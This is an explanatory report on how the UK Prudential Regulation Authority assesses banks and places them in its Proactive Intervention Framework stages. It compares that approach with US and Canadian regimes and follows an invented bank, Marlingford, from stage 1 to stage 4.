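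PRA directors Charlotte Gerken and Laura Wallis explained the change in the 2026 edition of *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, the PRA's annual letter to bank chief executives. They wrote that supervisors' work plans often run for longer than a year, and that fewer PSMs would give supervisors and banks more time to find and fix the main risks. Fewer meetings would also reduce the burden on banks, in line with the PRA's secondary objective on competitiveness and growth. White (2026), reporting for Reuters, linked the change to political pressure on financial regulators to cut red tape.

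Gerken and Wallis also wrote that the two-year cycle "has proven effective" for the firms already on it. They supported this by repeating that it suits long work plans and uses resources efficiently. They did not say whether supervisors had found problems as quickly as before, or whether the firms had fixed them sooner. The firms already on the cycle were probably smaller, since the PRA singled out larger ones for the 2026 change. A cycle that works for a simple mortgage lender might not suit a global bank whose business changes more in two years.

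The obvious risk is that supervisors may detect problems later. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait until the next PSM rises from six months to a year, and the longest wait from one year to two. This matters most for problems that build up slowly, such as careless lending or a board that no longer challenges its chief executive. The change makes little difference to a sudden bank run, which would be over long before the next review on either schedule.

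The PRA responds that supervisors will still discuss important matters with firms regularly and hold extra meetings when necessary. Banks will also keep submitting their regulatory returns, and supervisors can change a bank's PIF stage between PSMs. This is a reasonable answer for problems that supervisors recognise, but a weaker one for problems they have overlooked or explained away, because the PSM is when people from outside the team formally review its work. More conversations between the same supervisors and managers would not replace that review. The PRA could reduce the risk by arranging a short independent review in years without a PSM, but it has not announced one.

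The time saved also probably won't all go into finding risks. Woods described the two-year cycle to the Lords committee alongside the staff cuts, as part of making the PRA more efficient. If the PRA holds half as many PSMs with 9% fewer staff, some of that time will make up for the people who have left.

In the PRA's 2025 survey of firms, 95% of those that responded said they had an effective relationship with the PRA, down from over 98% in 2024. Woods thought that part of the fall came from including all credit unions for the first time. Only 438 of the 836 firms and groups surveyed replied, and Woods accepted that some people would be sceptical of a regulator asking firms about itself. A bank might also be satisfied with supervisors who miss its problems.

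### Does more attention make banks safer?

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are in trouble, so comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would associate close supervision with failure even if it helped prevent it. Researchers therefore need to find banks that get extra attention for reasons other than their own condition.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found such a reason in the geography of American supervision. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, and a regional Reserve Bank supervises the banks in each. A bank that would be one of the largest in a district with few big banks might rank much lower in New York. If Reserve Banks concentrate on the largest banks in their own districts, two very similar banks can get different amounts of supervision because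 of where they are based.

The researchers first checked records of supervisors' working time and found that the top-ranked banks in a district did get more attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. They then matched banks among the five largest in their district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared how the two groups performed.

The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits. This matters because critics often argue that strict supervision makes banks safer only by holding back their business.

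Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. The leading bank in a small district may have more loyal customers or stronger local connections than its match in New York, which could also make it safer. Researchers also can't learn much from this method about the very largest American banks, because they would rank at the top of any district and so have no suitable match. In the UK, the results are therefore probably more informative about medium-sized banks than about the largest banks, in Category 1.

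Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend studied how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisors' hours in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022). They built a mathematical model of a supervisor with a limited number of hours to spend on many banks. They then used data on actual working hours and bank outcomes to estimate how much supervision reduces risk and how much importance supervisors attach to banks of different sizes. In a simplified version of this reasoning, supervisors compare banks as follows:

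Value of extra hours at a bank = importance of the bank × reduction in its risk

Suppose supervisors have 100 spare hours. They could use them to lower a large bank's chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, or a small bank's by 2 points. If they consider the large bank 50 times as important, the hours are worth 50 × 0.1 = 5 there and 1 × 2 = 2 at the small bank, so they should choose the large bank. That choice lowers the average chance of failure across the two banks by only 0.05 points, compared with 1 point if they had chosen the small bank.

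Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend found something similar in the American data. Supervision significantly reduced risk, and supervisors gave larger banks disproportionate weight, especially after 2008. When the Federal Reserve moved hours towards large banks in those years, average risk across all banks went up. The study also found large economies of scale, so a bank twice the size does not need twice the hours. These estimates assume that supervisors divided their time sensibly according to their own priorities. If they were partly following habit or political pressure, that would wrongly appear in the estimates as a preference.

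The same trade-off exists in the UK. Assigning 20 people to HSBC while supervising most credit unions almost entirely as a group makes sense for a regulator whose main legal duty is to protect the stability of the financial system. It probably also means that more small firms fail than if supervisors were spread more evenly. The PRA accepts such failures individually, but the trade-off changes if many small banks are likely to fail together, because together they matter much more than each bank's category suggests.

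There is less British evidence on outcomes. In *Sending firm messages* (2017), Bank of England researchers David Bholat, James Brookes and colleagues used text-mining software to look for patterns in the wording of the confidential letters that supervisors send after PSMs. The PRA still had five impact categories at the time. The letters varied with how risky the bank was, and were more forward-looking and directive than those the FSA used to send.

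This is good evidence that the PRA's risk assessments affect what it tells banks, and that supervisors changed how they wrote after the financial crisis. The study did not test whether banks that got firmer letters became safer, and a bank can carry out even a very clear instruction badly.

The American findings give some reason to expect that closer supervision helps in Britain too, since banks in both countries borrow short, lend long and have little capital relative to their assets, but the size of the benefit may differ. Researchers cannot directly copy the method of Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser in Britain, because the PRA is a single national supervisor and a bank's regional ranking does not affect how much attention it gets.

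Researchers could compare banks just above and just below the score that separates two impact categories, since these banks should be similar in most respects apart from their supervision. Supervisors can override the score, so the researchers would need to know when they had done so. If some large banks move to two-year PSMs before others, the PRA could also compare how long supervisors take to discover problems in each group. Only the PRA and the Bank of England have the confidential data for either test.

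## Judging how close a bank is to failure

Supervisors place a bank in one of the five stages of the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) by weighing evidence under nine headings, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) calls its risk element framework. Potential impact, external context and business risk make up the bank's gross risk, meaning the risk before mitigation. The mitigating factors are management and governance, risk management and controls, capital, liquidity, operational resilience and resolvability.

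Supervisors use all nine elements to judge how much risk a bank poses to the PRA's objectives. They use only seven to choose its PIF stage, leaving out potential impact and resolvability.

### What worries supervisors

External context covers threats that a bank does not control, such as a recession, a fall in house prices or the collapse of a technology supplier that many banks share. In 2015, for example, the PRA saw that lending to buy-to-let landlords had grown quickly and that banks were forecasting more growth. It showed banks their own anonymised figures at a conference, hoping they would reconsider, according to *Frameworks for early supervisory intervention* (2018), a survey by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards. Each bank's plan could look reasonable by itself, and only the combined figures would show how many banks were counting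 on the same market.

Supervisors assess business risk through business-model analysis. They worry about a bank that depends on one product or one group of lenders, or whose profits look too good compared with those of similar banks. Fast growth is another warning sign, because a bank that grows faster than its market has often accepted borrowers whom others turned down. New loans take time to go bad, so the damage reaches the accounts only after a long delay, as Svoronos (2018) pointed out in *Early intervention regimes for weak banks*, a study for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI).

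Supervisors judge management and governance largely by how people behave. They would worry about a chief executive whom nobody contradicts, a board with no experience of the bank's newest business, or bonuses that reward this year's profits regardless of the risks behind them. The PRA checks whether staff challenge accepted practices and whether managers deal with risks in time, but it does not look for one right culture. The Dutch central bank has gone further and employed psychologists, among other specialists, to observe board meetings.

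Risk management and controls should catch a bad decision before it does much harm. Signs of weakness include repeated breaches of the bank's own lending limits, late or unreliable reports to the board, risk models that nobody independent has checked, and pay that rewards risk officers for the profits of the traders they are supposed to restrain. If the PRA finds risk management or governance significantly weak, it can make the bank hold more capital.

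Banks may use their capital buffers in bad times. Dipping into one is a warning sign but does not breach the minimum capital requirement. Supervisors also question the reported figures. A bank can report a comfortable capital ratio because it has valued its assets optimistically or set aside too little for bad loans, and a banking group can have plenty of capital in a foreign subsidiary but be unable to move it to the UK when needed.

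A bank's liquidity looks weak if it borrows mostly for short periods from a few financial firms, or if its lenders would withdraw their funding after a cut in its credit rating. Supervisors also check how many of its assets it has already pledged to creditors, since it cannot freely sell those for cash. If a bank has a large stock of liquid assets, they would want to know whether it has ever tested how quickly it could sell them.

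Operational resilience is the ability to keep services running, or restore them, after a disruption such as a cyber attack. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2013 framework had no separate heading for it. Supervisors now compare a bank's test results with its "impact tolerances", the limits it sets on disruption. If a bank decides that its payments must be restored within a day, but its tests suggest a severe attack would stop them for a week, supervisors have a specific reason to worry.

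The PRA does not publish weights for the seven elements, and a problem in one often starts in another. For example, depositors may be leaving because they doubt the bank's loans, in which case borrowing more cash would treat only the symptom. The Basel Committee therefore tells supervisors to separate symptoms from causes.

### Why impact and resolvability stay out of the stage

The PRA does not consider a bank's importance or the quality of the plan for its failure when assigning the bank's Proactive Intervention Framework stage, because neither indicates how likely the bank is to fail.

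If supervisors raised a bank's stage because it was important, Calderbridge, the invented Category 1 bank from the previous section, would sit permanently at stage 2 or 3 even though it was healthy. Stage 3 could then mean either a large, healthy bank or a small bank in trouble, and the Bank of England's resolution staff would not know which they had to prepare for. They might also start to ignore the higher stages, because Calderbridge would have been in one for years without failing.

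The opposite error, lowering a bank's stage because its failure would do little damage, could be worse. Pellbrook, the invented Category 4 bank already at stage 3, would drop to a lower stage. The PRA uses the PIF to give the FSCS reasonable notice that it may have to repay depositors. Small banks are the most likely to end in an FSCS payout, so this error would delay the warning where the fund most needs it.

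Including resolvability would also let a bank improve its stage without becoming safer. If Pellbrook tidied its customer records so that the FSCS could repay everyone quickly, its failure would be less harmful but just as likely.

### The five stages

The PRA defines the stages in words, without capital ratios or time limits.

| PIF stage | The PRA's name for it | What supervisors have concluded |
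|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk to viability | Normal supervision is enough |
| 2 | Moderate risk to viability | The bank has vulnerabilities in its finances, or deficiencies in its risk management or governance |
| 3 | Risk to viability absent action by the firm | There are significant threats to the bank's safety and soundness |
| 4 | Imminent risk to viability | There is a real risk that the bank will fail to meet the Threshold Conditions, but it may still be able to correct this |
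| 5 | In resolution or being actively wound up | The bank has failed or is closing |

Almost every bank has some weakness, so supervisors deciding between stages 1 and 2 have to judge whether the weakness could matter to the bank's survival. A board that doesn't understand the bank's main source of profit could, for example, but a badly written policy on staff expenses could not.

The line between stages 2 and 3 depends on what would happen if the bank carried on as it is. A stage 2 bank would probably survive, although its problems leave it more exposed to bad luck, while a stage 3 bank has to change course to remain viable. Two supervisors could agree on every fact about a bank and still disagree about its stage, because they are forecasting what will happen to it. The words "absent action by the firm" suggest that a plan to raise capital should count only once the bank has carried it out,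 though supervisors may be tempted to leave a bank at stage 2 if its managers have presented a convincing plan.

At stage 4, supervisors have begun to doubt that action will come in time or be enough. They now judge the bank against the Threshold Conditions, which cover more than capital. A bank with its capital intact could therefore reach stage 4 because it was running out of cash or had lost the managers it needed to operate prudently.

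Pellbrook might have reached stage 3 through its loans to property developers. Supervisors first moved the bank to stage 2 after finding that the board had repeatedly let lending exceed its own limit. Developers then began to default, and supervisors moved the bank to stage 3 because they forecast that losses would use up its capital buffers within 18 months unless it raised money or shrank. If investors now refused to buy new shares and the bank had only weeks before it fell below its minimum capital, it would belong at stage 4, even if one possible buyer was still looking at the accounts.

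Only the move to stage 5 is triggered by an observable event, the start of resolution or winding up. The other moves between stages depend on supervisors revising their judgement of the bank, which is why some countries also use fixed triggers.

### Fixed triggers in the United States

Congress introduced prompt corrective action in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, in which critics blamed federal agencies for doing too little, too late. The agencies must sort insured banks into five capital categories and impose certain measures on those in the lower ones. These categories measure how much capital a bank has, unlike the PRA's four impact categories. *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the enforcement manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), lists the main thresholds. The FDIC insures American deposits and supervises many banks.

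| Capital category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

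A bank falls into the fifth category, critically undercapitalised, when its tangible equity is 2% of its total assets or less. The first three ratios in the table compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan. Each uses a different definition of capital. The strictest is common equity tier 1, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. The largest banks also face a supplementary leverage test.

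A bank must pass all four tests to count as well or adequately capitalised. If it had a total capital ratio of 11%, a tier 1 ratio of 9%, a common equity ratio of 7% and a leverage ratio of 3.8%, the leverage ratio alone would make it undercapitalised. It could not then pay dividends, would generally have 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and would need approval to open branches or start new lines of business. If it became significantly undercapitalised, the FDIC would have to choose further measures, such as making it sell shares or dismiss directors. Regulators must normally place a critically undercapitalised bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, although they can extend this deadline.

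American supervisors keep some discretion despite these triggers. The FDIC can move a bank down one category if its condition or practices are unsafe, whatever its ratios, but it cannot use this power to declare a bank critically undercapitalised. The bank normally has 14 days to respond and can ask for a hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the triggers also don't limit the FDIC's other powers, so supervisors can act against a bank with excellent ratios if they think it is unsafe.

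### The trade-off between triggers and judgement

Supervisors who rely on judgement can act before a loss appears in the accounts, but they can also delay, which regulators call forbearance. They may fear that a strong measure will frighten depositors and cause a weak bank to collapse, or they may not want to admit that earlier supervision failed. They may also be tempted to wait until the evidence is indisputable, when it may be too late to save the bank.

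Supervisors also have an incentive to delay, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explained. When a bank has broken no rule, the supervisor has to prove that action is necessary and face complaints from the bank and perhaps from politicians. Doing nothing has few consequences for the supervisor in the short term. A fixed trigger obliges the supervisor to act and gives it some protection from lobbying and lawsuits.

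A drawback of judging a bank by its capital is that capital falls late. Capital is what remains after a bank subtracts its debts from the recorded value of its assets, so a bad loan may not reduce it until the bank admits the loss. Svoronos reported that 489 American banks and savings institutions became undercapitalised from January 2006 to March 2010, and that 291 of them had failed by the end of that period. The capital triggers therefore identified about 90% of the 325 institutions that failed, but often too late to save them. It is unclear from these figures how many of the other 198 survived because of the mandatory measures, and some may have failed later.

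Triggers also give weak banks a stronger reason to make their accounts look better than they are. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst supervisory rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports, as did 43% of those with the second-worst. Many regulators have set higher thresholds to gain time, but this does not make the reported figures more accurate.

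Some countries have looked for earlier signals. India's triggers include bad loans, and Singapore sets some of its triggers to take effect before a bank breaches a requirement. None of the six regimes that Svoronos examined used rapid growth as a trigger, despite its value as a warning, because it is hard to say when growth becomes excessive.

The European Union chose a compromise that requires supervisors to act on a poor enough rating without dictating the outcome. The supervisor has to investigate the bank, decide whether to intervene and record the decision, but does not have to impose any particular measure. This addresses forbearance quite directly, because a supervisor who does nothing has to write down why, but it still depends on the supervisor giving the bad rating.

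Britain also has some automatic restrictions outside the PIF. A bank that starts using the publicly disclosed part of its capital buffers faces limits on dividends and bonuses, whatever its PIF stage. This is a sensible use of a fixed trigger, since such triggers generally work best as backstops. Even in the United States, supervisors usually intervened at large and medium-sized banks before prompt corrective action applied, and used its formal triggers mainly on smaller ones.

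### Canada's staged guide

Canada's system is closer to the PIF. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the country's prudential regulator, rates each bank's risk from 1 to 8 and converts the rating into a stage from 0 to 4. OSFI introduced its first intervention guide in 1995. The current version, *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)*, includes rough time limits.

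| Canadian stage | Risk rating | OSFI's view of the bank's viability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Normal | 1 to 4 | The bank can withstand most normal adverse conditions |
| 1, Warning | 5 | There are concerns, but OSFI expects no effect on viability within two years |
| 2, Material | 6 | Viability could be at risk within two years if the bank does not fix its problems |
| 3, Serious | 7 | Problems could threaten viability within a year |
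| 4, Take control | 8 | The legal conditions for taking control exist or soon will |

OSFI also gives examples of what could put a bank in each stage. A bank that falls short of the capital OSFI expects for its particular risks might go to stage 1. If the shortfall is material and persists, and the bank has no clear plan to fix it, stage 2 becomes more likely. A material breach of one of its main capital buffers, again with no clear plan to restore it, could mean stage 3. The examples do not bind OSFI, but they give supervisors something to compare a case with, which the PRA's short definitions mostly do not.

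The time limits would also help the PRA. One supervisor could take "imminent" to mean a week and another six months, whereas "within a year" gives them a definite claim to debate and a date on which to check it. A bank that survives past that date may have been saved by the intervention, so its survival does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong.

In one respect, the Canadian stage is harder to interpret than the British one. OSFI revised its guide partly to reflect its newer responsibility to protect banks against threats such as foreign interference, according to its *Backgrounder*. A financially sound bank can now move up the stages because it poses a risk to national security, and the time limits do not apply in the same way. In OSFI's earlier guide (2023), stage 4 was still called "Non-Viability/Insolvency Imminent".

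OSFI keeps a bank's importance separate from its rating. If a troubled bank could harm others, OSFI may act sooner without rating the bank as closer to failure.

### Why banks do not routinely learn their stage

The PRA keeps PIF stages confidential because it wants investors and other market participants to form their own view of each bank, and because it fears that revealing its own view could destabilise a bank under stress. News that a bank was at stage 4 could start a run even if the rating was mistaken. Disclosing an impact category is much less dangerous because the category does not measure the bank's health.

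This is a strong argument against telling the public, but a weaker one against telling the bank's own directors. In 2012, the Prudential Regulation Authority said it would withhold the rating from firms so that they would not have to disclose it publicly. Companies with traded shares generally have to publish information that would significantly affect the share price, which could well include a move to stage 3.

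Other regulators do tell banks their rating or stage. The Basel Committee lists telling a bank its risk rating as a typical part of ordinary supervision. When Canada's regulator, OSFI, changes a bank's stage, it sends the chief executive and the board a confidential letter explaining what the bank must do to return to a lower stage and what could move it to a higher one. Canada's experience suggests that a regulator can tell a bank its stage without announcing it to depositors, though British disclosure law might make this harder.

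Secrecy also makes the rating less accurate, because a bank cannot point out a mistake in a stage it has not seen. Its directors get a letter about the bank's main risks after most Periodic Summary Meetings, which they can dispute, but they may not realise that supervisors have moved from thinking the bank should improve to thinking it will fail unless it does. They might guess from the measures supervisors demand, since the PRA publishes a list of possible actions for each stage.

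The PRA asks investors to judge a bank's viability for themselves, but they cannot see the PRA's letters to the board or the extra capital buffer that it sets for some banks in confidence. Outsiders also cannot test whether stage 3 banks fail more often than stage 2 banks. The PRA could allow this by publishing old figures on how many banks were in each stage and what happened to them. Because so few banks fail, it would have to avoid identifying those that recovered, but figures several years old would be unlikely to start a run.

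### Predicting distress with statistics

Regulators have long used statistical models to help identify weak banks. The Bank of England had an early one called the Trigger Ratio Adjustment Mechanism, which combined statistics with supervisors' judgements about a bank's profits, risks and controls. The US Federal Reserve has a model that estimates a bank's chance of failing or becoming critically undercapitalised within the next two years.

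In *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (October 2019), Bank of England researchers Suss and Treitel used banks' confidential regulatory returns to predict which banks supervisors would consider high-risk. Their data ran from 2006 to 2012, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the supervisor. According to *Predicting bank distress in Europe* (2025), a European Banking Authority staff paper, they compared six methods: two forms of logistic regression, a traditional way to estimate the probability of an event, and four machine-learning methods.

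Random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, did best. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen distressed bank a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Suss and Treitel also used the Brier score, which penalises a model for confident predictions that turn out wrong. Returns from the same bank tend to resemble each other, as do returns from the same quarter, so they kept related returns together when they divided the data for training and testing. Otherwise a model could have scored well because it had been trained on other returns from the same bank.

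A model that predicts bank distress can miss a bank that is in trouble or raise a false alarm about a healthy one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Random forest also performed best when Suss and Treitel varied how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. In a made-up example, 12 of 300 banks are heading for distress. A model that catches 9 of the 12 and wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy banks would raise about 38 alerts, roughly three in four of them false. If supervisors made it more sensitive, it might catch 11 but flag a quarter of the healthy banks, raising 83 alerts in total. With so many false alerts, even a good model is better suited to choosing which banks to examine than to setting their stages.

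According to Central Banking's *Machine learning can help spot bank distress*, the researchers predicted supervisors' assessments because these could reveal trouble earlier than outright failure, which other studies had mostly used. Few British banks fail in any period, so this choice probably also gave the model more cases to learn from. But the model therefore learned to predict what supervisors thought. If FSA supervisors wrongly considered a bank safe in 2007, the model would have learned to make the same mistake.

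Suss worked in the Bank's UK Deposit Takers Division, so the research was close to everyday supervision. The two researchers intended it to help supervisors step in earlier, but it is unclear whether supervisors ever used the model to set PIF stages.

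## What supervisors and the bank do at each stage

When supervisors move a bank to a higher stage of the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF), they have to consider what action to take. The Prudential Regulation Authority publishes a list of "possible supervisory actions" for each stage. It says it "will" take some of them and "may" take others, but none is automatic, unlike the measures attached to American capital thresholds. Supervisors choose the actions that suit the bank's problem.

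The list separates recovery from resolution. Recovery is the bank's own attempt to restore its finances, with supervisors pressing it to act. Under resolution, the PRA, the Bank of England and the FSCS prepare for the bank to fail.

| PIF stage | Recovery: what the bank may have to do | Resolution: what the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep a recovery plan ready | Plan how they would handle the bank's failure |
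| 2 | Send extra reports, fix weaknesses by a deadline, update its recovery plan and perhaps start using it | Collect information for a contingency plan and test the bank's depositor records |
| 3 | Replace managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, stop growing, give up some activities, meet tighter capital or liquidity requirements, use options from its recovery plan | Step up contingency planning, if they have not already done so |
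| 4 | Take larger measures to a timetable, and complete any sale of assets or of the whole bank | Confirm that everything is ready for the bank's failure, including the data |
| 5 | Nothing further, because the recovery has failed | Resolve the bank or oversee its winding up, and repay depositors or help to fund a transfer |

The authorities start preparing for failure while they still hope to avoid it, because a bank run can be over in days and correcting faulty records for tens of thousands of depositors may take months. If the bank recovers, the preparation will have taken some staff time and done little harm, as long as nobody outside hears about it.

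### Stage 1: a healthy lender

Marlingford is an invented Category 3 bank that takes savings from households and small companies and lends mainly on mortgages. It has £5 billion of assets, of which £4 billion are loans. It has £400 million of capital and £2.5 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 400 ÷ 2,500 = 16%.

Marlingford's minimum is 10%, or £250 million. The standard rules account for 8%, and the other 2% is Pillar 2A, which the PRA sets for each firm to cover risks that the standard rules miss or only partly capture, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA PS15/26 Pillar 2A review phase 1* (2026). It must also hold buffers of 4.5%, for a total of 14.5%.

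The bank earns £40 million a year before loan losses. Defaults cost it £16 million, or 0.4% of its loans, and it pays the rest to shareholders. Its liquidity coverage ratio is 180%, and the usual minimum is 100%. This ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of severe stress.

| Marlingford's PIF stage | Capital | Capital ratio | Annual rate of loan losses | Liquidity coverage ratio |
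|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400 million | 16.0% | 0.4% | 180% |
| 2 | £390 million | 15.6% | 1.25% | 160% |
| 3 | £310 million | 12.4% | 3% | 130% |
| 4 | £265 million | 10.6% | 3.25% | 105% |

At stage 1, Marlingford needs a recovery plan that lists what it could do under stress, such as selling loans or issuing shares. Its board has to challenge and approve the plan. Since April 2026, small domestic deposit takers such as Marlingford have had to review their plans only every two years instead of every year. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS10/26* (2026) still requires an earlier update if something material changes, and the PRA can ask for one at any time. A bank that overlooks a material change could therefore enter a crisis with a plan nearly two years old.

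The Bank of England decides in advance how it would handle each bank's failure. Marlingford has no current accounts and few links to other banks, so the Bank plans for insolvency and an FSCS payout. If the Bank finds a substantial obstacle to its plan, it can act even though the lender is healthy, and the lender gets four months to propose a solution. If the proposal is inadequate, the Bank must order the lender to take particular measures. The lender then has a month to explain how it will carry them out.

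### Stage 2: repairs with a deadline

Over two years, Marlingford lends £800 million to small hotels, a business that none of its directors knows well. Loan losses rise to £50 million a year, which turns its profit into a £10 million loss. Its capital ratio barely moves and would not alarm anyone. During an inspection, however, supervisors find that managers approved a third of the hotel loans as exceptions to the bank's own lending rules. They move Marlingford to stage 2 because of its weak controls.

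The supervisors ask for monthly figures on the hotel loans and give the bank six months to tighten its approvals. They also order a skilled person report on the value of the hotels. The PRA can hire the expert itself or let the bank do so, but the expert works for the PRA either way. Marlingford also has to update its recovery plan, because the old one predates the hotel lending and assumes buyers would pay full price for any of the bank's loans. The PRA could tell the bank to activate the plan at this stage, but the bank still has more capital than its buffers require.

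The PRA must also tell the FSCS as soon as reasonably practicable when a bank's financial difficulties may require the FSCS to step in. It does this mainly through the PIF, under its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) with the FSCS. The FSCS can then check the bank's Single Customer View, a file that adds up each depositor's accounts and shows how much the FSCS protects.

Suppose Marlingford's file contains two records for some customers because the bank once merged two computer systems. A customer with £80,000 under each record would appear to have £160,000 of protected savings, although the limit is £120,000 in total. The file might also still use the old limit of £85,000. The PRA replaced that limit in December 2025 (Bank of England, *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000*, 2025), and *PS24/25* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2025) required banks to update their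 systems. Either mistake could delay a payout or make it wrong.

A bank must send the file within 24 hours of a request, or of its depositors losing access to their money. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Depositor protection* (2025), the PRA and the FSCS can ask for it at any time, including in routine reviews. This helps keep PIF stages confidential, because Marlingford's staff cannot conclude from a request that supervisors are worried.

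### Stage 3: restrictions on the business

Tourism then slumps and loan losses reach £120 million in a year. Marlingford's other earnings of £40 million offset part of this, leaving it with an £80 million loss and £310 million of capital. It is now using its buffers and, at this rate of loss, would fall below its £250 million minimum in about nine months. Supervisors move it to stage 3.

Marlingford already faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses because it is using its buffers, so supervisors concentrate on other measures. They want the bank to replace its chief risk officer, stop making hotel loans and cap its total lending at £4 billion. They also want it to use an option in its recovery plan and sell £80 million of new shares.

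The PRA could also raise Marlingford's capital requirement, but this might backfire. An increase of one percentage point would lift the minimum by £25 million and cut the bank's room for further losses from £60 million to £35 million. The bank would then be closer to breaching its requirement without being any weaker. Higher requirements are more useful at stage 2, when investors are more likely to buy new shares, although supervisors then have less evidence that the bank needs more capital.

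Meanwhile, the Bank of England's resolution staff collect the information they would need if Marlingford failed, such as which suppliers run its systems and which banks might want to buy it.

### When the bank refuses

Marlingford's board agrees to replace the chief risk officer but not to stop lending to hotels. The directors expect tourism to recover and think they can charge high interest rates while other lenders stay away. Supervisors usually try to settle such disagreements through discussion, but they can use their legal powers if that fails.

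Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA can demand information, commission skilled person reports and refuse some of a bank's requests, such as one to start a new activity. It can also change the permission under which the bank operates or impose a requirement on it, and either step could force the bank to give up a line of business. The PRA says it will sometimes use these powers early instead of keeping them as a last resort.

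Before using a formal power, the PRA is likely to consider the bank's PIF stage, the likely impact of its failure, and how confident supervisors are that the bank will do as they ask voluntarily. Marlingford's failure would cause only minor disruption to the financial system. But the bank is at stage 3 and has refused a direct request, so its supervisors recommend a formal ban on new hotel loans.

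The supervisors cannot impose the ban themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024) assigns such decisions to a committee. Which committee decides depends on the bank's impact category and how much the decision would affect the bank or the PRA's objectives.

| Impact category | Significant effect | Moderate effect | Low effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prudential Regulation Committee | Supervision, Risk and Policy Committee | Supervision Assessment Panel |
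| 2 | Supervision, Risk and Policy Committee | Supervision Assessment Panel | Panel of heads of division and managers |
| 3 and 4 | Supervision Assessment Panel | Panel of heads of division and managers | Panel of heads of division and managers |

Banning Marlingford from its fastest-growing business would affect the bank significantly, so the case goes to the Supervision Assessment Panel. The same decision about a Category 1 bank would go to the Prudential Regulation Committee, without the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, who normally sits on it. The PIF stage does not affect the choice of committee, so even a Category 4 bank on the point of collapse would not have its case heard by the most senior people.

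A committee usually has at least three members and tries to reach a consensus. If it cannot, the majority decides and the chair breaks ties. The PRA generally requires that at least one decision-maker did not help gather the evidence.

The panel sends Marlingford a first supervisory notice, the document the PRA uses when it imposes a requirement on its own initiative. The requirement can take effect at once, on a stated date, or after the bank has had a chance to challenge it. This ban takes effect at once, because a bank with several weeks' warning could rush to make more hotel loans.

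Marlingford normally gets at least 14 days to respond, although the PRA can shorten this. The bank can ask for more time, present its case in person and bring a lawyer. The panel does not normally discuss the substance of the case privately with the supervisors while deciding. Marlingford's lawyers point out that the bank has already promised loans to 11 hotels and could be sued if it breaks those promises. The panel accepts this and exempts the 11 loans in a second supervisory notice. Marlingford can still refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court.

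The PRA follows a different procedure for some other decisions, such as refusing an application or cancelling a bank's permission against its wishes. It first sends a warning notice with its proposal and reasons, and the bank has at least 14 days to respond. If the PRA goes ahead, it issues a decision notice, which the bank can usually challenge in the Tribunal, and then a final notice.

In an emergency, two officials at least as senior as the members of the usual committee can make the decision instead. They must agree, and at least one must not have helped gather the evidence. If Marlingford were about to send £200 million to a foreign affiliate that evening, the two officials could stop the payment without waiting for the committee.

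These safeguards cover formal decisions, but much of what supervisors do is informal. A bank cannot appeal against its PIF stage and is not routinely told what it is. If the bank gives in to an informal request, it has no notice to challenge either. Everyone on the committees for Category 2 to 4 banks is a PRA employee, so the Tribunal is the main outside check. But a bank losing £80 million a year may fail before a Tribunal hearing can help it.

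### When the public finds out

The PRA must generally publish information about supervisory, decision and final notices. It normally keeps warning notices private, but can publish some after consulting the people concerned. It cannot publish information if it thinks this would be unfair or endanger a firm's safety and soundness. Harm to a bank's reputation is not normally enough on its own to prevent publication.

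The exception for safety and soundness would probably apply to Marlingford. Savers who read that the PRA had banned their bank from its fastest-growing business might well withdraw their money, and the PRA would have helped to cause the failure it was trying to prevent. However, keeping the ban secret lets savers deposit more money without knowing that supervisors think the bank may fail, although the FSCS covers most of them.

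Enforcement is separate from these supervisory measures. If the PRA finds that Marlingford broke its rules, it can fine or publicly censure the bank and ban individuals from working in regulated financial services. A separate Enforcement Decision Making Committee decides contested cases. The Bank of England updated its approach to enforcement in November 2024, after a 2023 Act added to its powers. A fine would reduce Marlingford's capital, so it would not help the bank survive.

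### Stage 4: the last chance to recover

Six months later, Marlingford has lost another £45 million and has £265 million of capital, only £15 million above its minimum. It expects to lose £30 million in the next three months, which would take its ratio down to 9.4%. Supervisors therefore move it to stage 4.

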